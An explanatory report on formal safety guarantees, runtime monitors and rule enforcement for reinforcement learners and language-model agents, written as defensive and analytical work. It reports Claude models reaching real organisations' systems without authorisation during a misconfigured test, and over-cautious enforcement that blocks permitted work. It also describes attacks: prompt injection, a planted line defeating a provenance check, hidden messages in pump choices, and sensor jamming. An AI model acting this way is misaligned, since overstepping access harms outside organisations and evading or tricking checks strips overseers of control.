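When several agents share an environment, the risk to one depends on what the others do. Jansen and colleagues calculated the risk from each ghost separately and combined the results as if the risks were independent. This can understate the danger, because the safest escape from one ghost may lead straight to another. This is probably part of why the shield did badly with three ghosts.

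If the other agents are also learning, their behaviour changes and the shield's probabilities become outdated. *Think Smart, Act SMARL! Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies Yang and colleagues' formula to several learners at once. Risk budgets add up across agents, just as failure bounds do across the parts of a larger system.

Most shields also require exact knowledge of the current state. Some need a definite yes or no from each sensor, so a detector that gives a 40% chance of fire to one side counts as "no fire". Yang and colleagues' method uses the 40% directly. They found that rounding these probabilities to yes or no made the agent less safe, even though the sensors were over 99% accurate.

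To give a sound guarantee, the shield would have to track the probability of each state the system might be in, given all past observations. Even a reservoir with 11 levels has infinitely many possible combinations of these probabilities, so the least achievable risk is much harder to compute. Heck and colleagues point to existing shields for hidden states and for several agents, but their own guarantees assume a single agent and a fully known model.

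### Removing the shield after training

A learner trained with a shield loses its protection if it is deployed without one, because the protection lasts only "as long as the shield is used", as Jansen and colleagues put it. The learner never experiences what happens after a blocked action, so it does not learn to avoid such actions.

Suppose the reservoir's learner keeps a table of each action's estimated value at each level, counts pumping costs as negative rewards, and starts every entry at zero. A shield with an absolute threshold of 1% forces it to pump strongly at levels 1 to 3. The entries for strong pumping at those levels become negative, while those for cheap pumping stay at zero because the learner never tries it there. If the engineers then remove the shield, the learner will prefer cheap pumping at the levels where it is most dangerous. If it already pumps cheaply at higher levels,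 removing the shield raises its failure rate from 1.33% to 11.6%.

A network trained through a logic shield may still be unsafe without it. Yang and colleagues note that their method trains the network to be optimal in combination with the shield, so training without the shield would generally produce a different network. Penalties for unsafe proposals can make the network itself safer, but only testing or a separate proof would show whether it is safe enough to run alone. It is safer to deploy the shield with the controller and include the shield's risk table, state estimates and code in the trusted base.

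## When the world model or the specification is wrong

The central objection to Safeguarded AI is that a proof about a controller holds only for the world model and specification as written. Better proof search or proof checking does not answer this objection.

In the reservoir example, a modest error in the model makes the certified bound far too low. For the controller that always pumps strongly, the certificate (1/4)ˣ bounds the probability of failure from level 5 at 0.098% if strong pumping raises the water 80% of the time. If the true figure is 70%, the reservoir runs dry in 1.43% of runs, nearly fifteen times the bound.

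The smaller the certified probability of failure, the larger the factor by which such an error understates the risk. In a tank with no upper limit, the certified risk from level 10 is about 1 in a million, but with the weaker pump it is about 1 in 4,800. When the certified probability is very small, the engineers' confidence in the model may therefore be a better guide to a town's risk. If they think there is a 10% chance that the pump is the weaker one, their overall probability of failure from level 5 is 0.23%, and most of that comes from the weaker pump, which the proof doesn't cover.

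### Dickson's objection and the replies

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argued that nobody will soon obtain strong guarantees about how AI systems behave in the physical world. His best evidence is the track record of formal verification. A proof that a drone cannot crash would be worth a great deal of money, so some would probably exist already if they were practical. The successes have been narrower. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification to show that the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars would not fail because of its own bugs, but their proof did not cover the descent itself or a defective transistor in the computer. Dickson cites figures showing that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would still leave a failure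 rate of around 40%.

Dickson adds that the most serious AI threats involve people and other living things, which are the hardest to model. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Data on starting conditions are also scarce. Scientists at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

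Nora Ammann replied to Dickson and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, arguing mainly that a model can be sound without being exact. The claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody can predict the temperature. A model that allows for everything the real system might do, and some things it wouldn't, still supports valid proofs, and it doesn't need complete data about the starting conditions.

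The two sides disagree about whether such a model can be tight enough to be useful. A model in which other drivers may do anything is sound, but no self-driving car would pass because every journey could end in a crash. Ammann's example is a proof that a virus cannot infect people. Scientists would model how each of the virus's proteins interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, within a tiny patch of cell membrane, rather than simulate the whole body. Ammann accepts that this test would also reject some helpful gene therapies. Even this proof might be far too hard. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compared the biology that such proposals require to a thousand years of progress.

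Safeguarded AI does not require a failure rate of zero, although Dickson also describes supporters as seeking one. Dalrymple's example specification permits harm with a probability of up to 1 in 10,000, and Dalrymple and colleagues also define guarantees in terms of probabilities. Dickson's point that a weak bound provides little assurance is better. A 1% chance that a DNA synthesiser makes a dangerous pathogen would not be reassuring, especially if someone who wants the pathogen can keep trying.

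Ammann limits the approach to areas with well-understood science and no chaotic dynamics, such as electricity grids and supply chains. The approach does not suit chatbots, or problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Ammann thus concedes much of Dickson's case. Dickson's examples of synthetic DNA and misinformation are strong arguments against the boldest claims for formal verification, but much weaker ones against a proof about a reservoir. A grid probably falls in between, because engineers understand its physics well but not the behaviour of everyone connected to it.

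AI might make good models easier to build. Dickson expected it to help with proofs, but not much with models and specifications until it was so powerful that the help would come too late. Ammann expected it to help with all three soon enough to matter. The machine-written software proofs of 2026 confirm that AI can help with proofs, as both expected. They are little evidence of whether it can help with models and specifications in time, since a processor's model largely comes from its manufacturer.

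Ammann also points out that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least lets people inspect those assumptions. This is an advantage, but testing the real pump has the advantage of not needing a model of it.

### Certifying a family of models

Engineers who doubt the figure of 80% but are confident of at least 70% can look for a certificate that holds throughout that range. Take V(x) = (3/7)ˣ and let p be the probability that strong pumping raises the water. The expected next value is

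(3p/7 + 7(1 − p)/3) V(x).

The factor in brackets is 1 when p = 0.7 and falls as p rises, so V is a valid certificate for every p of at least 0.7. The probability of failure from level 5 is therefore at most 1.45%. This bound holds even if p changes from step to step, as long as p never drops below 0.7.

An interval Markov decision process extends this idea to a whole world model by giving each transition a lower and an upper limit on its probability. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) treats the uncertainty as an opponent called nature. After the controller picks an action, nature tries to make it fail by picking probabilities that lie within the limits and add up to 1. A guarantee must hold whatever probabilities nature picks.

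Nature can have nearly 3.9 million extreme choices for some actions with 21 possible next states, but finding the worst one for a single step is easy. Nature first gives every next state its minimum probability, then assigns the rest to the worst states, raising each to its maximum before moving to the next. Bahmani and colleagues alternate this calculation with one that finds the best controller against nature's current choices, until neither side can improve. They tested the method on models of a drone and a spacecraft with up to 7,200 states and 14.9 million transitions. This is a good size for such models, although a few thousand states describe a drone only coarsely.

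For specifications without a time limit, it matters whether a probability range includes zero. Suppose a stuck valve opens on each attempt with a probability between 0.1% and 1%. It will almost surely open eventually. If the range starts at zero instead, the valve may stay shut forever. Bahmani and colleagues show that when no possible transition has a lower limit of zero, the methods for ordinary Markov decision processes still determine which outcomes are certain. Otherwise the verifier has to solve a game against nature, which is harder.

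*Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) proves that samples alone cannot certify that an unknown system reaches its goal with probability 1. For example, a valve that has failed to open in every trial might never open or might open extremely rarely, however many trials there have been. Certification becomes possible if engineers also know a positive lower bound on the probability of every possible transition.

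#### The price of caution

Suppose a designer knows only that strong pumping works at least 70% of the time and cheap pumping between 55% and 65%. In the worst case, strong pumping works 70% of the time and cheap pumping 55%. The table compares controllers that pump strongly at low levels and cheaply at higher ones. The last column applies if the original figures of 80% and 60% are correct.

| Levels with strong pumping | Failure rate, original model | Failure rate, worst case | Strong-pumping steps per run |
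|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 3.4% | 15.7% | 1.0 |
| 1–3 | 1.3% | 9.5% | 1.8 |
| 1–4 | 0.51% | 5.3% | 2.8 |
| 1–5 | 0.19% | 2.8% | 4.3 |
| All | 0.10% | 1.4% | 8.3 |

With a limit of 5%, the original model allows the cheapest of these controllers, but the worst case requires strong pumping up to level 5. If the original model was right, the town pays for more than four times as many strong-pumping steps as it needed. A wider range is more likely to contain the truth, but it raises this extra cost.

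Intervals can also be more cautious than the engineers' knowledge justifies, because they ignore links between quantities. Suppose the two settings use different pumps, and the maintenance crew has time to service only one of them properly. Strong pumping works with probability 0.8 − u and cheap pumping with probability 0.6 + u, where u is an unknown number between −0.05 and 0.05. An interval model allows both pumps to be at their worst at the same time, so it gives a failure rate of about 12% for the controller that pumps strongly at levels 1 and 2. But no value of u makes both pumps bad, and the highest failure rate for any u is 4.5%, which is within the limit.

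A parametric Markov decision process keeps the link by writing the probabilities as formulas in u. Mallik and Žikelić extend supermartingale certificates to such models with a simple trick: they treat the parameter as a part of the state that never changes. The certificate can then depend on it. For the controller that always pumps strongly,

V(x, p) = ((1 − p)/p)ˣ

is a certificate for every p above one half. It gives a bound of 0.098% at p = 0.8, 1.45% at p = 0.7 and 3.1% at p = 2/3, so engineers can see how quickly the guarantee weakens as the pump gets worse.

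Mallik and Žikelić's algorithm searches for polynomial certificates. It sorts the possible parameter values into those for which it can prove the specification, those for which it can prove the opposite, and those it can't decide. They tested it on three versions of a one-dimensional random walk. In one version, neither of the two solvers they tried could settle seven eighths of the parameter values within 15 minutes, so the method is far from ready for a grid.

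One of their guarantees is only that a suitable controller exists for each value of the parameter u, and that controller may depend on the value. Engineers who don't know u cannot build a controller that uses it, so they need either a certificate that covers every value of u for one fixed controller or an estimate of u from data. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) studies how to learn uncertain MDPs from samples.

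In an interval model, the worst-case failure probability occurs at the ends of the ranges, so the analysis only needs to consider extreme choices. This is not always true of a controller's loss, which is how much worse it performs than the best controller for the same model. *Flexible Near Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (2026) gives a three-state example where this loss is greater inside a range than at any extreme. Verifying claims about the loss exactly can be very hard even for a fixed controller, so the paper derives certificates that are sound but sometimes too cautious.

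The parameter may also vary from place to place. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) considers a controller that must work in environments nobody has seen yet, such as a company's future reservoirs. Its method learns an interval model for each of a random sample of environments, then bounds the probability that the controller misses its target in a new one. In a simpler case, suppose engineers fix a controller in advance and verify it in 59 randomly chosen reservoirs. If it passes in all of them, they can be 95% confident that it would pass in at least 95% of similar reservoirs. The paper's method also allows for engineers knowing each sampled environment only approximately.

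These methods protect only against errors the engineers thought of. In every model in the reservoir's family, the water moves one level at a time. Suppose there is also a 1% chance at each step that a water main bursts and the level drops by three. The expected next value of (1/4)ˣ is then 63% above its current value, even if the pump works exactly as modelled. No range for p includes this case.

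### Monitoring the assumptions at run time

Engineers can also watch for signs that the model is wrong. In a random system, one step is not enough to tell, because the water sometimes falls even when the pump works as modelled. A monitor has to accumulate evidence over many steps without raising too many false alarms. An ordinary statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run on fresh data every week, would raise a false alarm about once every twenty weeks.

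Giacobbe and colleagues solve this with a sequential test, which remains valid however long it runs. Their monitor places imaginary bets against the certificate:

1. It starts with a wealth of 1.
2. Before each step, it stakes a share of its wealth on the certificate's value rising by more than the certificate condition allows on average.
3. After the step, it wins or loses in proportion to the difference.
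4. It raises an alarm if its wealth reaches 1/δ.

As long as the certificate condition holds, no betting strategy makes money on average, so the wealth is a supermartingale. Ville's inequality then limits the probability of a false alarm over the system's entire life to δ, which is 5% for an alarm threshold of 20.

For the reservoir, take V(x) = (1/4)ˣ and score each step by the change in V divided by the largest possible decrease. A rise in the water scores −1 and a fall scores +4. If strong pumping works 80% of the time, the average score is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 4 = 0. Suppose the monitor always stakes one eighth of its wealth. A rise then multiplies the wealth by 0.875 and a fall multiplies it by 1.5. If strong pumping actually works only 70% of the time, the logarithm of the wealth grows by an average of

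0.7 ln 0.875 + 0.3 ln 1.5 ≈ 0.028

per step. It has to reach ln 20 ≈ 3.0, which takes about 106 steps, or roughly nine runs. One eighth is the best fixed stake for this particular fault. A monitor that doesn't know the fault in advance would usually need longer.

#### Harm before the alarm

The reservoir has a 12% chance of emptying at least once in those nine runs. The monitor limits how long the town relies on a bad model, but it can't prevent an early accident.

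Smaller errors take much longer to detect. If strong pumping works 78% of the time, the failure rate is nearly twice the certified one. Even with the best stake, the alarm takes about 2,450 steps, or 276 runs, to go off. The chance of at least one failure in that time is 39%, compared with 24% if the model were right.

Giacobbe and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations with a 5% false-alarm limit. They compared monitors that weight all past observations equally, favour recent ones, or favour those from nearby states. Monitors that favour nearby states work best when the model is wrong only in certain places, for example if a robot slips more than expected on the steepest part of a hill but behaves normally elsewhere.

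| System and fault | Alarms in 50 runs, equal weights | Alarms in 50 runs, nearby states favoured | Median delay, nearby states favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, 8% heating loss | 0 | 50 | 3,043 observations |
| Building, 12% heating loss | 0 | 50 | 732 observations |
| Tanks, burst probability 0.35 | 0 | 0 | no alarms |
| Tanks, burst probability 0.45 | 0 | 34 | 28,507 observations |
| Control input 5% too weak | 19 | 16 | most runs without an alarm |
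| Control input 20% too weak | 50 | 50 | 2,264 observations |

They also changed the dynamics for 16 neural controllers with learned certificates. The monitor that favours nearby states raised an alarm in 43% of runs, compared with about 11% for the other two. A missed violation is not necessarily dangerous, because many certificates have some margin. But the theorem limits false alarms, not missed violations, so the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the model is right. Giacobbe and colleagues do prove that a persistent violation eventually triggers an alarm with high probability if the monitor's bets suit that violation. Halving the size of the violation quadruples the number of observations in that guarantee.

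A monitor also collects data only on the states that the system visits. If the pump's intake is so high that strong pumping never works at level 1, the reservoir runs dry in 0.39% of runs, four times the certified rate. The water reaches level 1 only in those runs, so nobody sees the fault before it causes an accident. Deliberately testing the pump at low water, with a backup supply ready, would find it much sooner.

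Large surprises are easier to detect. If a burst main lowers the water by three levels in one step, the monitor's wealth grows by a factor of 11.5. A simpler rule would work even better here, since such a drop is impossible under the model and the monitor could raise an alarm immediately.

After an alarm, the system can hand over to a backup controller, as a runtime verifier does when it rejects an action. But the backup may depend on the assumption that has just failed. The reservoir's backup is strong pumping, which offers little protection when the strong pump is faulty. The town would then need another source, such as water from a neighbouring network. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest deploying a system only for a limited time, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless somebody has verified it again. The new proof can use the latest data.

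When a proof depends on a world model, engineers have a good reason to monitor that model, and they can use the proof to identify which assumptions to watch. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* approved of monitoring but called it "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee!" This would be right if the guarantee were unconditional.

### Errors in the specification

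Even a perfect world model doesn't help if the specification requires the wrong behavior. A monitor that compares the model with the world won't detect this error, because the system behaves exactly as the model predicts.

**Omitted harms.** The reservoir's specification limits only the probability of an empty tank. If the water comes from a river, a controller could meet that limit while draining the river and killing the fish. The reservoir's world model has no variable for the river, so the specification can't include a requirement to protect it. Covering an omitted harm may therefore require changing the model as well as the specification. Similarly, a DNA synthesiser that provably never makes a virus capable of entering human cells might still make one that destroys wheat.

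A specification can also allow effects that nobody intended. If both pump settings are acceptable at 100 steps, a controller can encode a 100-bit message in its choices, perhaps for another AI that reads the pump's power consumption. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the AI's solution is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that solution or refuse, which conveys at most one bit. This would be too strict for most controllers, so designers could instead limit how much information the AI's choices can carry.

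**Harm defined through sensors.** The specification should refer to the water itself, even though the computer reads the gauge. If the specification is "the gauge never reads 0" and the gauge's float jams at level 1, every controller satisfies it, including one that leaves the pumps off. A controller that learns by trial and error might even discover how to jam the float. The world model should also include the gauge and the ways it can fail, so that the proof has to cover the cases where the reading is wrong.

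Some harms are hard to define. Dickson's example is misinformation, since a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context. Another commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could write a specification that stops an AI from exploiting human psychology, or a sound model of that psychology. Ammann's general answer is to specify which states a particular system must not enter, rather than define harm as a whole. This works for water levels and voltages, but it doesn't answer the commenter's question. An AI that talks to the operators could still do harm by persuading them.

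Better methods of eliciting what people want a specification to rule out can fix some of these errors. Ammann proposes that AI systems search for surprising situations that a draft specification permits. An assistant might show residents a full reservoir beside a dry river and ask whether that is acceptable. Most people could probably answer this more reliably than they could check a formula. Outside auditors could then check that the formula matches its plain-language description and that every quantity in it refers to the world, not just to a sensor reading.

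This is easier to audit than written principles used to train a chatbot, because it is often unclear how they affect its behaviour. But elicitation can't find a harm that neither the people nor their AI assistants think of. Assistants built from the same model may also share blind spots, so it would be sensible to use assistants built from several different models.

### Disagreements about acceptable risk

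People may agree on what counts as harm and still disagree about how much risk to accept. Ammann, like Dalrymple, wants collective deliberation to settle this, and formal tools can help by showing what people would have to give up under each limit on risk.

In the table of reservoir controllers, for example, suppose each step of strong pumping costs one extra unit, and use the original model. Extending strong pumping from levels 1–2 to levels 1–3 then costs about 0.8 units per run and prevents about two failures in every hundred runs. This is worthwhile if a dry reservoir does at least 39 units of harm. The next extension, to level 4, is worthwhile above about 125 units, and the one to level 5 above about 470. A household with bottled water might put the harm at 50 units, and a dialysis clinic at 10,000. They would therefore want different controllers, and the calculation can't determine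 whose valuation should count for more.

The question put to residents must also make clear what period the risk covers. A resident who accepts a 5% risk may be thinking of a year, while the specification refers to a single run. If the reservoir goes through 50 runs a year, a 5% failure rate per run means a 92% chance of at least one dry spell in a year. Even the controller that pumps strongly up to level 5 has a 9% chance per year.

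Deliberation can sometimes remove the conflict. If the clinic had its own tank, it might accept the households' preferred limit for the main reservoir. Engineers would add the tank to the world model and write a second, stricter requirement for the clinic's supply. If nobody will pay for the tank, some public authority still has to choose the limit, and the clinic's patients may face a risk they voted against.

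## Runtime rule enforcement for language-model agents

Suppose the town's water company also uses a language model to answer customers and pay refunds. The model reads messages, decides what to do next, and acts by calling tools, which are programs that might look up an account, send an email or transfer money. Such a system is called an agent. Most of the methods that work for the reservoir's controller don't work for this agent.

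A shield needs a list of all possible states, but nobody can write one for an agent whose state includes the whole conversation, every document it has read and the company's database. There is also no agreed model of the environment. Engineers can measure how often strong pumping raises the water, but not how often a customer's next email will contain a trick. Language models are also far too large for static verification. They have billions of parameters, many more than the networks that verifiers handled in the 2026 competition, and they accept almost any text. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, says it is currently impractical to statically verify whole systems that contain a language model, and presents runtime verification as a complement.

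A runtime verifier can check an agent's tool calls without analyzing how the model produced them. To move money, for example, the model has to issue a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments, such as the account and the amount. The verifier can compare this request with a rule before the tool runs.

### One refund, step by step

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, give a refund rule that would suit the water company. The agent may not pay a refund until somebody has approved it, and no refund may exceed $42. In simplified temporal logic, the rule is

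(no refund until approval) and always (if refund, then amount ≤ 42).

Suppose an employee has given approval and the agent proposes to pay $50. ContrAgent, the system that Xiao and colleagues built, handles the proposal as follows:

1. The proposed call triggers the check. ContrAgent holds the call back, so no money has moved yet.
2. It evaluates each term of the rule from the call's arguments and the record of the session. "Approval has occurred" is true, "this is a refund" is true, and "amount ≤ 42" is false.
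3. It works out what these values mean for the rule. No later action could make up for a refund above the limit, so the call would break the rule permanently.
4. It rejects the call and removes it from the record, since the refund never happened.
5. It tells the model which rule the call would have broken and, where possible, what to do instead. The model might then propose $40.

ContrAgent rejects rule violations by default, but a rule's author can instead have it redirect the agent to a safe alternative or pass the decision to a human.

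Enforcement of a rule like this is certain if every path to the payment tool goes through the verifier, the verifier's code is correct, and each term of the rule depends only on the call's arguments and on reliably recorded events. Every refund that goes out has then passed the check, even if an attacker controls everything the model reads. Present models could probably prove the verifier's code correct. The verifier needs no backup controller here, because withholding a refund leaves the money where it was. In other tasks stopping can be dangerous, as when a household robot stops halfway through cooking and leaves the stove on.

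The guarantee covers only what the rule literally requires. Two $40 refunds each pass, although together they come to nearly twice the limit. ContrAgent can keep running totals, which would catch this, but its counters cover only a single session, so a customer who came back the next day could still collect the second $40.

Blocking also works better for prohibitions than for duties. If a rule requires the agent to eventually confirm each refund by email, no single call breaks it, because the email could still come later. ContrAgent reminds the model of unfinished duties at the end of the session and records a violation if the model still doesn't act. A rule that requires the email as the next action is easier to enforce, since the verifier can reject any other action. Two such rules might require different next actions and leave the agent stuck, so ContrAgent also tests whether all the rules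 in its library can be satisfied at once.

### Five designs and their test results

Designs differ in how much of the check they leave to a language model or to statistics. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. One rule is triggered by a money transfer and asks the user to confirm if the recipient is outside the user's family. Other enforcements stop the agent, carry out a preset action or have the model re-examine its plan.

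*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write the policy as a Python program, then uses a program verifier to prove that the code meets its stated conditions. *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses a second agent to check the first agent against rules that a language model has extracted from policy documents. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025), earlier called Pro2Guard, predicts violations using a Markov model learned from logs.

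| Design | Test | Violations, without → with | Tasks completed, without → with | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Simulated household robot | Up to 79% of dangerous tasks → 0% | 58.6% → 54.3% of safe tasks | 1.1 ms per check |
| ContrAgent | Customer service | 68% → 2% of forbidden tasks | 91% → 90% | 0.135 s per task |
| VeriGuard | Agents under attack | 51.9% → 0% of attacks | 42.1% → 63.3% | — |
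| ShieldAgent | Six websites | 54.6% → 36.5% of completed tasks | — | 31–34 s per recorded run |
| ProbGuard, warning the model | Simulated household robot | 40.6% → 14.1% | 59.4% → 47.7% | Under 50 ms per decision |
| ProbGuard, stopping the agent | Simulated household robot | 40.6% → 2.6% | 59.4% → 10.4% | Under 50 ms per decision |

The table shows that fixed rules can prevent most violations in a well-defined task with only minor drawbacks. The tests differ too much to rank the designs.

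### When the arguments are explicit

Xiao and colleagues compared ContrAgent with two simpler ways of enforcing the same customer-service procedures. Writing the procedures into the model's prompt blocked 94% of forbidden tasks, but the agent became so cautious that it completed only 64% of permitted ones. Asking a second language model to judge each call blocked 98% of forbidden tasks, but the agent completed only 24% of permitted ones. With a weaker model, the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. Because ContrAgent's check doesn't depend on the model, a company can change models without testing every rule again.

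Several other systems check an agent's actions against formal rules. *VIGIL* (2026) turns each decision into one query to an SMT solver, which also identifies the call that broke the policy. *AgentLTL* (2026) covers training as well as enforcement, and *MENTOR* (2026) applies shielding to procedures.

It is harder to be certain when the argument is itself a program. Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions, and it tried to run 422 programs. Their rules flagged 333 of them. In two of the 25 risk categories, the programs didn't contain the fault the instruction asked for. Without those two categories, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91%. Human reviewers then allowed 58 of the flagged programs to run because they were harmless.

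A rule that looks for the delete command "rm" will miss a script that deletes the same file in another way, and no checker can determine what every program will do. A company could avoid this problem by giving the agent a tool that only moves a named file from one folder to another. The tool's arguments would then specify the whole effect, and the company could enforce a rule about folders as reliably as one about refunds.

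Writing good rules takes effort, so Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write them. Its rules caught 87% of the risky code but only 71% of the dangerous household actions, and they prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios. One rule meant to stop harmful pouring banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. Another failed to flag putting a kettle full of wine on the stove. A person can at least review and correct such rules, and a corrected rule gives the same result every time if fixed code computes its terms.

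### Proved code with guessed inputs

VeriGuard's proof has the form

{precondition} policy code {postcondition}.

Nagini, an existing verifier for Python, checks the proof that if the precondition holds when the code starts, the postcondition holds when it ends. For example, the postcondition might be that the code never approves a refund above $42. But a language model first reads the agent's text and extracts the values the code needs, so the code doesn't read the tool call directly.

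In one example from the instructions for this extraction, the text asks the agent to email alex@example.com and a person called Dona Jhonson. The expected output lists two addresses, but the second, dona@example.com, appears nowhere in the text. A proved policy that bans email to outside addresses would then approve an address the language model had made up, while the real message might go to a different one.

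Miculicich and colleagues also found little evidence that the proof itself stops attacks. When they added VeriGuard's components one at a time, generating a policy cut the average attack success rate from 53.5% to 10.0%, and the rate reached zero before they added formal verification. A language model that received the same information and judged each action also stopped every attack. VeriGuard's measured advantage over this judge is that it interferes less with the agents' tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, agents completed 63.3% of their tasks under VeriGuard and 40.2% under the judge.

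The system's response to a violation strongly affected both how many attacks succeeded and how much work was completed. Ending the whole task stopped every attack but left no task completed. Telling the agent about the violation and asking for a new plan preserved most of the work, but 11.9% of attacks still succeeded because the agent could ignore the advice. Blocking the suspicious tool call and asking for a new plan worked best.

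On a benchmark of access rules for websites, VeriGuard with GPT-4o caught 99% of forbidden actions, but the rules allowed about 9% of the actions it blocked. If the code meets its stated conditions, these errors must come from the conditions themselves or from the extracted values, neither of which the proof covers. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that a user must confirm that the conditions express the intended policy.

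### Rules that can be outvoted

ShieldAgent relies more on language models. GPT-4o extracts temporal-logic rules from policy documents, and further model calls determine whether each condition in a rule is true, for example whether a web page contains private data. A formal check then tests the rules against those answers. The check is exact, but its result can be wrong if the answers are wrong. If a decision depends on ten independent judgements that are each right 98% of the time, all ten are right only about 82% of the time.

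The final decision is also a matter of degree. Training gives each rule r a weight θ_r. For each option, acting or not acting, ShieldAgent adds up the weights of the rules that the option satisfies. If the totals are s₁ for acting and s₀ for not acting, the probability assigned to acting is

P(act) = e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₀)).

ShieldAgent allows the action if P(act) exceeds P(not act) by at least a chosen margin.

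Suppose a customer is owed a refund that nobody has approved. Paying it breaks a rule that requires approval, which has weight 2, and not paying it breaks a rule that requires prompt refunds, which has weight 0.5. Then s₁ = 0.5 and s₀ = 2, so P(act) is about 0.18 and ShieldAgent blocks the payment if the margin is zero. If training had reversed the weights, P(act) would be 0.82 and the payment would go through without approval. Soft weights are useful when a language model may have extracted a rule wrongly, but a poor choice for a rule that must never be broken.

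In tests on recorded runs of web agents, ShieldAgent classified 90–92% of runs correctly and raised false alarms on 4–6% of safe ones. GPT-4o, when asked directly, was correct 73–76% of the time and took a fifth as long. When ShieldAgent advised an agent during live tasks, the share of completed tasks that followed every policy rose on all six websites. On GitLab, a software platform, it rose from 22.8% to 50.7%, so nearly half of the completed tasks there still broke a policy.

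### Predicting violations from logs

ProbGuard tries to intervene earlier than the other designs, which mostly react to the agent's current action. In Wang and Wei's example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. ProbGuard describes each moment by a few true-or-false statements, such as "the stove is on" and "the robot is in the kitchen". It counts how often one combination of true and false values follows another in the logs and turns the counts into a Markov chain. At run time, it looks up the probability of staying safe from the current combination. If that probability is below a threshold, it stops the robot or adds a warning to the model's prompt.

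With a threshold of 90%, stopping the robot cut unsafe outcomes from 40.6% to 2.6%, but at least 87% of tasks then ended without an accident but unfinished. Warning the model instead preserved much more of the work, but the model can ignore warnings, so they don't guarantee safety.

Part of the problem may be a shortage of data. ProbGuard estimates the probability of moving from one state to another as

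(n + 1) / (N + k),

where N is the number of recorded moves out of the first state, n the number of those that went to the second, and k the number of possible next states. The extra 1 keeps an event that hasn't happened yet from getting a probability of zero. Suppose the logs contain five moves out of a state with three possible next states, and none of the five led to the unsafe one. The estimated risk is still 1/8, or 12.5%, so a 90% threshold would stop the robot there.

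Wang and Wei used 30 recorded runs per task. By their analysis, estimating a risk to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence takes between 185 and about 100,000 runs, depending on the task and the kind of guarantee. They say they were testing usefulness, not certifying the model. Even with enough runs, the guarantee would cover only sampling error. It would not cover errors caused by a missing statement, such as whether a pan is on the stove, or by a new version of the language model that behaves differently from the one in the logs.

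ProbGuard was also tested on a simulated self-driving system that contains no language model. The longest warning before a violation was 38.7 seconds, but it required a 70% threshold, at which ProbGuard also raised alarms in every safe run. With a 30% threshold there were no false alarms, and the warnings came between 0.01 and 15.8 seconds ahead, the shortest of which is too short to be useful.

### What the record has to contain

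A runtime verifier can enforce a rule requiring approval only if it can detect approvals. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this by running formal monitors over recorded agent runs. The five general rules required some form of approval before risky actions such as deleting files, moving money or sending data outside. The monitors flagged 70% of successful attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in emails and other content that the agent reads, but they also flagged 29% of ordinary runs. If one run in a thousand contained a successful attack, the monitors would raise about 420 false alarms for every real one.

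AgentDojo's recordings contain no approvals, so the rule "no transfer without approval" in effect prohibited every transfer. In the banking tasks, the monitors flagged 97% of successful attacks and 79% of ordinary runs. On a second benchmark, four different monitoring programs, one of them built on a formally verified core, flagged exactly the same 347 of 483 attacks, so the logic was not at fault and a better checker would not have helped.

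Rules that used more of the history did better, for example by checking where a payee's details came from. But an attacker can write into that history. One planted line defeated a simple version of this check in 94–99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Kekatos and colleagues fixed this by accepting a payee's origin only if it was tied to the lookup that had returned it.

Xiao and colleagues also tested rules based on the origin of data, using AgentDojo. Their rules block a call if its target came from a tool's output, the user never mentioned it, and it is not among the legitimate targets for the task. In replayed runs, the rules cut the attack success rate on GPT-4o from 47.7% to 11.1% and blocked almost no ordinary work. These results probably overstate the protection, because the legitimate targets came from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a real company wouldn't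 have. An attack in a replay also counts as stopped at the first blocked call, while a live agent might try another route.

Across 22 models, 82% of the attacks that got past the rules involved no harmful tool call. Some only distracted the agent from its task, and others succeeded through what the agent wrote in its reply. For example, a water company's agent can harm a customer without calling any tool by saying that unsafe water is fine to drink.

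### A test environment that was not isolated

A rule can also fail because the verifier was given false information about the world. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected, and neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew.

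A runtime verifier enforcing the rule "attack a system only if the environment is isolated" would have allowed every attack if it had taken the value of "isolated" from the test's description. The check would have been deterministic and its proof valid, but the value would have recorded only what people believed about the environment.

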